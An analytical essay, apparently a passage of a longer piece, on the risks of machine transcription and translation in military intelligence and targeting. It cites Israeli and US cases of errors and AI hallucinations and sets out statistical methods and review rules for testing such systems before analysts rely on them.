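The post was public and its caption was short and undamaged, which made it easier to work with than any intercept. An Arabic speaker could have checked it in seconds, so a shortage of linguists hardly explains the arrest.

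The photograph should have helped, since a man at his workplace is likely to say good morning. But the police saw a bulldozer in it and found the threat more believable. Comparing the Hebrew with Facebook's English translation would not have helped either. The two roughly agreed because the same company's software had produced both.

The Professional Interpreter also describes two American traffic stops in which troopers used Google Translate to ask Spanish speakers for permission to search. In Kansas in 2017, "Can I search the car?" came out as something closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In Pennsylvania in 2018, one of the driver's answers came out as nonsense about a bear and a suitcase, but the trooper carried on without using the professionally translated consent forms he had in his vehicle.

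American courts threw out the evidence from both searches because the drivers had not given proper consent. They could do so because the defence was able to challenge the translations, and in the Kansas case professional interpreters examined the exchange. The subject of an intercept can rarely challenge its translation. According to +972 Magazine, Israel can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for six months at a time, without charge or trial, on evidence it does not disclose. If that evidence includes a mistranslated transcript, neither the detainee nor a lawyer can point out the error.

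### Machine-made Hebrew in the West Bank

+972's sources said that commanders in the West Bank can read raw intelligence in machine-translated Hebrew without knowing Arabic or going through the language centres of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The commanders then choose suspects for arrest from growing lists. One source said that sometimes "it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month in his area".

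The Associated Press had reported a rule that seems to conflict with this. The Israeli military told the agency that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any phone conversation translated from Arabic and any intelligence used to identify a target. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), a shorter version of the story, says more loosely that someone who knows Arabic is "supposed to" check translations.

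Both accounts could be true. The military may apply the rule to air strikes but not to arrests, or commanders may read the Hebrew before anyone has checked it. The rule as reported also doesn't specify whether the officer has to listen to the audio. An officer who reads only the Arabic transcript can catch a bad translation but will accept any fluent Arabic sentence that the speech recogniser invented.

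The army's spokesperson did not answer detailed questions from +972 and its partners, but said that professionals lead a rigorous process "to ensure maximum accuracy of the intelligence information". Intelligence sources told the reporters that accuracy was not necessarily the most pressing issue in the West Bank. They were more concerned about the number of arrests the models make possible, since a vague suspicion is often enough to detain someone. If they are right, a linguist who corrected every transcript would remove some people from the lists but leave many others there for things they really said.

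Unit 8200 has also been building a large language model for spoken Arabic. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, said in a 2024 lecture that existing models could process only standard Arabic. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, some of it from surveillance. *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, the Guardian's account as carried by the Irish Examiner, describes the material as phone conversations and text messages. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and +972 could not establish whether the army had used it.

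A model trained on real dialect should make fewer mistakes than one trained on the news. But the telephone conversations had to be transcribed before the model could learn from them, and if software transcribed them, the model may have learned from some words the software invented.

The intended use could also take officers further from the recordings. Some employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the project as reservists. The company's co-chief executive, Ori Goshen, told +972 that an officer could ask such a model whether two people had ever met, but he warned that models of this kind often give answers that make no sense. An answer drawn from thousands of calls summarizes them, and checking it would mean finding the few calls it came from.

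### Wrong translations in Israeli targeting

The most specific account of a translation error in targeting comes from an intelligence officer who told the Associated Press that some targeting mistakes he had seen were based on faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. In one instance, the software mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first. The officer said he happened to be there and caught the error, which could otherwise have added people talking about payments to target lists.

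This was a mistranslation, not an invention, since somebody said the word. It is hard to catch by comparing the translation with the source, because both meanings are in the dictionary. Playing the recording of that one sentence might not help either. The checker would need to know what the rest of the conversation was about, and finding that out takes longer than approving a line of Hebrew.

The officer gave no details of the other mistakes he said he had seen, so outsiders cannot tell whether they led to strikes or were caught in time. His account of the payment error deserves more weight because it is specific and first-hand, but it is still one man's word, and the Associated Press did not report seeing the transcript.

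He also described a captured or intercepted Excel spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" and at least 1,000 names. It was an exam list from one area of Gaza, but the system misidentified the students on it as potential militants. The spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in several people's files, and the officer said they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed. The mistake was about what kind of list it was, and he did not blame a translation. The names may all have been correct.

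Machine text can also influence a decision without appearing in the file. Lavender, an Israeli system, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. An officer who used it told the Associated Press that the inputs include intercepted phone calls. An invented sentence could raise someone's score by a few points, and an officer who sees only the score couldn't check the sentence. +972 Magazine reports that the army knew Lavender had an error rate of 10 percent, but that figure covers errors from all causes.

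The Israeli military told the Associated Press that its analysts use AI to help identify targets but examine them independently, together with high-ranking officers. It said the tools produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy" and had often helped minimise civilian casualties. It declined to answer detailed written questions about commercial AI products.

Microsoft declined to comment to the Associated Press and did not answer written questions about the cloud and AI services it provides to the Israeli military.

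### Heavy use of OpenAI's models

In March 2024 the Israeli military used nearly 200 times as much Microsoft and OpenAI technology as it had before the week of the October 2023 Hamas attack, according to internal Microsoft data seen by the Associated Press. It relied heavily on transcription and translation tools and on OpenAI models, though which models is not clear from the data. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which buys access to the models through Microsoft's Azure.

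The article then notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can make up text, including racial commentary and violent rhetoric. Nothing in the reporting shows that Whisper invented text in connection with any air strike, though a reader could easily conclude that its inventions led to strikes. The phrase "OpenAI models" could mean the chatbots, which do not transcribe in the same way, and Microsoft sells its own speech recogniser. Establishing that link would require the recording, the transcript, the name of the program and evidence that the false words affected the decision.

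Much is unknown about one strike described in the same article. In November 2023, an Israeli air strike in southern Lebanon hit the car in which Hoda Hijazi was driving her family away from the fighting, killing her three daughters and her mother. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, and that the error could have arisen at any point, for example from earlier faulty information or from hitting the wrong vehicle. The military denied using AI during the strike itself and refused to say whether AI had helped select the target. Nobody has reported a wrong transcript or translation in this case.

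Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School speaking for himself, asked the Associated Press whether anyone should base such decisions on things a model could be making up. The question is fair whether or not anyone has done so yet.

### The Chinese ship

The most serious recent case involved no known translation error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that an intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

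Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the error.

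CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The many other articles about the incident repeat CNN's account, so they add no independent evidence.

The signals intelligence may have included machine-translated material, but nobody has said so, and a linguist might not have caught the mistake. The case is useful mainly for what happened after the chatbot answered. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in the standard format. Once the chatbot's guess was in that format, officers preparing to board a ship had no visible reason to doubt it. A machine translation pasted into the same kind of report would look just as trustworthy.

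The military had no common procedure that might have stopped the report earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials told CNN there is no single standard for checking AI output, and that different parts of the government use different systems under different rules. One of CNN's sources said this kind of hallucination was not isolated in the intelligence community. That may well be true, but the source is anonymous and gave no other examples.

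### The case for leaving output unchecked

The best argument for using unchecked text is that most collected material would otherwise go unread. Suppose 20 of 10,000 calls matter and the linguists have time for 500 (these numbers are also made up). If they choose at random, they will find about one of the 20. If software picks 500 that include 15 of the 20, they will find those 15. The software still misses five, some perhaps because of smoothed-over passages, but without it the service would miss about 19.

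In practice, linguists start with the phone numbers of known commanders rather than choosing calls at random, so the gain is smaller than that. The gain is still a strong argument for unchecked sorting, as long as someone then listens to the calls the software selects. It is also a reasonable argument for unchecked gists of material that nobody would act on directly, such as calls used to form a rough picture of what soldiers complain about. A few false sentences in a thousand calls would hardly change that picture, unless the software tends to invent the same complaint.

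The argument is much weaker for reporting and targeting, where waiting for a linguist to listen would cause only a short delay. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the Associated Press that the military now approves hundreds of strikes a week with AI, whereas a single strike used to take up to 20 people a day or more to review. If there were 300 strikes a week, each based on five four-minute calls, there would be 100 hours of audio to check. Eight full-time linguists could do this if checking takes three times as long as listening. The true number of calls per target could be far higher than five, but the service only needs to check the ones it relies on.

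Sometimes there isn't time even for that. A service should act on an unchecked text when the chance that it is right, *p*, is high enough:

p > C / (B + C)

Acting on a text is worthwhile when the chance that it is right exceeds C/(B + C), where B is the benefit of acting if the text is right and C is the harm of acting if it is wrong. For a warning that shells are about to land on a trench, B might be 100 times C, because the men lose little by taking cover for nothing. The threshold is then about 1 percent, and the commander should pass the warning on at once. If the harm of striking the wrong house is four times the benefit of striking the right one, the threshold is 80 percent. An analyst who has only a fluent translation of a bad line cannot tell whether the chance that it is right is above 80 percent.

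Defenders of automation also point out that people make mistakes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) reported on a US missile strike that killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school. Critics had suspected AI, but former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. That was not a translation case, but a human checker also missed the error in the payment case, and the people who transcribed Chicago police radio often disagreed about the words.

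But people and software tend to make different mistakes. A linguist who confuses two meanings does so only in the calls she handles, and may later realise she was wrong. A program that translates "payment" as part of a grenade launcher may do so in thousands of calls about rent and wages. A linguist can also mark a word as doubtful, which most of the software does not do. Human error is therefore a better reason to have a second person check the calls that matter than to leave them unchecked.

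A check is much less useful if the checker defers to the software. Mimran said that some officers might be lazy, while others might be afraid to contradict the machine and turn out to be wrong. The officer who caught the payment error worried that colleagues who have to find targets quickly, some of them under 20, might jump to conclusions. +972's earlier investigations found that human approval of Lavender's targets served only as a "rubber stamp". A service can record that linguists approved every translation even if none of them played the audio.

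Even a careful linguist will miss some errors if she hears only the calls that support the accusation. The man accused of discussing weapons may have explained in another call that he was talking about hunting rifles. If the recogniser garbled that call, the search used to build the case would not have found it.

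## Testing a system before it is trusted with intercepts

A service that can't check every transcript has to decide in advance which ones need a linguist. Published error rates are a poor basis for that decision because almost none of them come from intercepts, so the service needs to test the software on its own material. An article on FedScoop similarly recommends that American agencies test translation tools on samples of their own documents for each use, and have qualified people compare the results with human translations.

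### What average accuracy leaves out

An average score can look good while the system invents names or writes sentences over static. An acceptance test should therefore include at least these measurements:

| What to measure | Test material | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Words written for empty audio | Static, squelch bursts and dead air from the service's own receivers | Clips with any words |
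| Recovery of real speech | Short phrases under the same kinds of noise | Phrases that appear in the transcript |
| Added content | Calls and pages that a linguist has already translated | Statements with no basis in the source |
| Names, numbers, dates, places and negations | Segments chosen because they contain them | Items with any part wrong |
| Speakers | Calls with short replies and interruptions | Words under the wrong label, and labels that match nobody |

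The service has to judge a recogniser's results on empty audio together with how much speech it recovers, since a recogniser that rarely outputs any text will do well on static.

Scoring rules can hide invented text. NIST's *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan for the IARPA MATERIAL Program* (2021) describes a common format for reference transcripts. Any words the recogniser writes during a stretch of static count as insertions if the annotator left that stretch blank, but are not counted as errors if the annotator marked it "ignore". To catch invented text, a service should always leave static blank in its reference transcripts.

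The service also needs separate results for each language and channel. Suppose 90 percent of the test segments are in Arabic and 10 percent in Kanuri, and the system invents text in 1 percent of all segments. The rate could still be 0.1 percent in Arabic and 9.1 percent in Kanuri. If the service has too few recordings from one channel, it can play clean speech over that channel and record the result, as the RATS researchers did.

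### The whole chain, and every new version

A test of the whole chain compares the final English with the audio, so it would have exposed the error in the constructed order to hold fire, whereas testing the translation model on correct Russian would not.

Testing the parts of a system as well as the whole helps to locate a fault. In the MATERIAL programme, teams had to translate the same recordings twice, once from their own recogniser's transcripts and once from correct human transcripts. If an added statement appears only in the translation of the machine transcript, the fault probably starts in the recogniser.

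A test result applies only to the version the service tested. Google's Somali score fell by 20 points between 2023 and 2025. Moving Whisper to serving software without its silence thresholds can change the output over static, even if the model stays the same. NIST had the MATERIAL teams rerun their systems on data from an earlier phase, and a service can do the same with a fixed set of recordings that the vendor has never seen. It can compare the old and new output automatically and give a linguist only the segments that changed.

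The test should include repeated runs of the same version. According to the GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism*, newer translation tools can change the meaning each time they run, from "grain" to "gas" to "weapons".

A system also needs another test when the subject changes. The MATERIAL plan included one for the case where a government user has a general-purpose Farsi translation model and suddenly needs it for unfamiliar material. Teams got a small amount of the new material and limited time to adapt their models, and were then scored on a separate set.

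### How many segments are enough

Suppose a system invents text in a fraction *p* of all segments. The chance that *n* independent segments contain no invention is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show that a system invents text in fewer than 0.1 percent of segments, the service needs to test about 3,000 segments and find no inventions. A demonstration with no inventions in 100 segments only shows that the rate is probably below 3 percent. A system that invents text in 1.4 percent of segments, the rate Koenecke's team found for Whisper in 2023, would produce no inventions in 100 segments about a quarter of the time.

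A good system can also fail the test. A system with a true rate of 0.01 percent has a 26 percent chance of at least one invention in 3,000 segments. One invention raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 percent. The service could instead decide beforehand to test 4,750 segments and allow one invention. That gives the same 0.1 percent bound, and the good system would pass 92 percent of the time instead of 74 percent.

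The calculation assumes that the segments are independent, but ten segments from one bad call are not. Taking one randomly chosen segment from each call is safer. The calculation also assumes that the linguist finds every invention. If she misses one in five, the service needs 3,750 clean segments instead of 3,000.

The bound applies only to the mix of material in the sample, so each combination of language and channel needs its own sample. Five languages on four channels make 20 combinations, or 60,000 segments at 3,000 each. At two minutes per segment, checking them takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one linguist. A service that can't spare the time can check 300 segments per combination and restrict how it uses the output. Finding no invented content in any of the 300 would show a rate below 1 percent.

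### Asking readers what the text said

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Defense Language Institute tested translation software by asking people questions about its English translations. They adapted the US military's language-proficiency test, which uses the government's skill scale. At Level 1 a person understands simple sentences, at Level 2 factual paragraphs, and at Level 3 opinions, hypotheses and implications.

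*New Measures of Effectiveness for Human Language Technology* (Jones, Shen and colleagues, 2005) describes a test in which English speakers read machine translations of the Arabic test passages and answered questions about them. Passing required 70 percent correct answers. The readers generally passed Levels 1 and 2 but failed Level 3, so they could find basic facts but not understand what was only implied.

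*ILR-Based MT Comprehension Test with Multi-Level Questions* (Jones, Herzog and colleagues, 2007) reports a test in which 49 people answered questions about 24 documents from newswire, newsgroups, broadcast news and talk radio. Each person saw some documents in human translation and others in machine translation. They answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with human translations and 74 percent with machine translations. With machine translation, the score was 80 percent for newswire but 66 percent for talk radio, the material closest to an intercepted conversation.

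The number of corrections a translation needed explained only about a third of the variation in comprehension. One news passage needed relatively few corrections, with an edit rate of 24 percent, but no reader could answer a question about a name because the software had left it out. Instructions for a foot massage had an edit rate of 48 percent, yet every reader understood that the massage should start with oil. A service could use this kind of comprehension test to learn which errors matter to its analysts.

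The comprehension test would miss most invented text, because the people who wrote the questions used the Arabic originals and the human translations and never saw the machine output. If the software had added a shipment of rifles to a news report, none of the questions would have been about rifles. A modern version should include questions whose correct answer is "the text doesn't say". It should also have readers list every person, place and weapon mentioned, so that a linguist can check for items that are not in the source.

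The old software also gave readers more warning. Readers in the 2007 test took 15 percent longer over machine translations, probably because much of the text was garbled. Fluent invented text would not slow them down in the same way.

The same laboratory later tested speech translation in conversation. Jones, Gatewood and colleagues (2014), in *Standardized ILR-Based and Task-Based Speech-to-Speech MT Evaluation*, analysed 220 role-plays between English-speaking soldiers and Pashto speakers, and measured how often the participants completed military tasks. That test is sensible for a checkpoint, where a soldier can repeat a question if the answer makes no sense, but less so for intercepts, because an analyst can't ask the speakers to repeat themselves.

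### MATERIAL's retrieval score

NIST scored each English search of the foreign-language material like this and averaged the results:

score = 1 − (share of relevant items missed + β × share of irrelevant items returned)

The number β sets how much false alarms lower the score. Suppose a service has 6,010 calls, of which ten mention a depot. A search for depots returns eight of the ten and 30 other calls. It missed 0.2 of the relevant calls and returned 30/6,000, or 0.005, of the irrelevant ones. With β at 40, the programme's usual setting for searches, the score is 1 − (0.2 + 40 × 0.005) = 0.6, which was also the target. One missed call lowers the score as much as 15 false alarms, which is a reasonable balance if a linguist will listen to the results.

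In *Beyond Ranked Lists*, Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) report final-phase scores of 0.785 to 0.850 for text and 0.653 to 0.795 for speech. Their system beat the other teams' systems in five of six conditions. These are good results for sorting, but a system can score high and still produce a transcript full of wrong words.

A further stage tested the summaries. NIST's *Evaluation Plan for the IARPA MATERIAL Program* (2018) specifies that judges see the query and an English summary of at most 100 words, but never the document. People who knew both languages had separately established which documents were relevant. If the software invents the word "depot" in a call about a wedding and the judge accepts the summary, the result counts as a false alarm.

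The test usually doesn't penalize inventions in summaries of calls that really are relevant. A summary could name the wrong man as the owner of the depot, and the judge would still be right that the call is about a depot. Inventions on subjects that nobody searched for also go unpenalized. In an additional exercise, teams had to submit the parts of the Farsi source that their systems had relied on. A service could require any summary to come with its source passages, so that a linguist can go straight to them.

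### What official bodies publish

American law already requires some testing. The U.S. Code directs the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common uses. Its examples of those uses include machine translation but not speech recognition. Other provisions require policies on continuous monitoring, on when to retrain or retire a model, and on tracking the other systems that a retrained model affects. That last requirement suits a cascade well. The law itself sets no maximum error rate.

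Much of the published guidance is general. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers a wide range of AI systems. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), announced a toolkit for managing the risks of generative AI. CDAO also hired Scale AI to build evaluation sets for language models, and DefenseScoop (2024) gives organising the findings of after-action reports as an example of their use. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI and JSP 936, a 2024 British defence directive, also apply to AI in general.

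ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to cite the most original source in a form usable for analysis, according to its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. An analyst who can't read Pashto could argue that the machine translation is the usable form. A service should therefore also require a link to the original recording or page and the name and version of the software used.

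Under a separate ODNI rule on Arabic names, writers should put the original spelling in parentheses after the English one where possible, so that "vital forensic information is not lost".

Federal News Network reports that a newer intelligence standard also covers how to cite AI-generated reporting. The standard applies to open-source material, so it doesn't settle how to label a machine-translated intercept.

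More rules may follow. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as reported in May, includes changes to intelligence agencies' AI standards and a review of how the agencies use AI to support targeting.

### The LILT deployment

CDAO's contract with LILT is an example of what the public can learn about a large deployment. *LILT Receives Award to Address Intelligence and Foreign Language Challenges* (Yarborough, 2024) announced a contract worth several million dollars. A later announcement on PR Newswire describes a platform for text, video and audio that supports work ranging from training materials to "direct action missions".

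The announcement's detailed evidence comes from a US Army school that teaches an 11-month officers' course in Spanish. Translating the course used to take a year, but with LILT the school did it in a few weeks and at lower cost. The announcement also claims dramatically better accuracy. One officer says the software can learn that "fires" is a military function and not a burning building. The same officer says students get a "100% accurate understanding" of the material, which no test on a finite sample could establish.

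The announcement gives no error rate and mentions no independent test. DefenseScoop reported the award from the same press release, so its article isn't separate evidence of accuracy. The speed is believable and valuable to the school, but the school had conditions that a Pashto call on a bad line lacks: clean written texts, a well-resourced language pair, and students who could read the result and question anything odd.

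Another officer praises LILT as the only translation tool that learns as it is used. If it does learn from use, the version that passes an acceptance test in January may behave differently by June. A service using it for intelligence would need to freeze the model between tests or retest it regularly.

A tool bought for teaching can end up in intelligence work. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* exempts AI that a department supplies to its intelligence arm only if the AI is not used for intelligence purposes and does not run on intelligence networks. The tool therefore loses the exemption once someone uses it on captured papers for intelligence.

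### Matching the review to the result

Test results should determine what analysts may do with unchecked text in each language and channel:

| Test result | Review rule |
|---|---|
| No test for this language and channel | Use the text only to choose recordings for a linguist |
| Frequent words over empty audio | As above, and mark text from stretches where a separate detector found no speech |
| Few inventions, but much speech missed | Follow up what a search finds, but never treat an empty search as evidence that nobody mentioned the subject |
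| Few inventions, but many wrong names or numbers | Allow unchecked gists for background, and have a linguist check every name and number before it enters a file |
| Many words under the wrong speaker | Have a linguist listen before attributing a statement to anyone |
| Inventions below 0.1 percent and good results elsewhere | Allow unchecked text for background, and have a linguist listen before a report or action relies on it |

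Even the best result doesn't justify reporting unchecked text, because analysts don't choose segments at random. Suppose a system invents text in 100 of 100,000 segments, a rate of 0.1 percent, and 20 of the inventions mention an attack. If people really mention an attack in 60 other segments, an analyst searching for attacks finds 80, of which only 75 percent are real. That is below the 80 percent certainty needed in the earlier example of a strike on a house.

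Linguists should keep checking after the service starts using the system. If they check 60 random segments a week in one language and channel and find no inventions for 50 weeks, they will have 3,000 clean segments and an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the rate of invention. The count goes back to zero when the service installs a new version.
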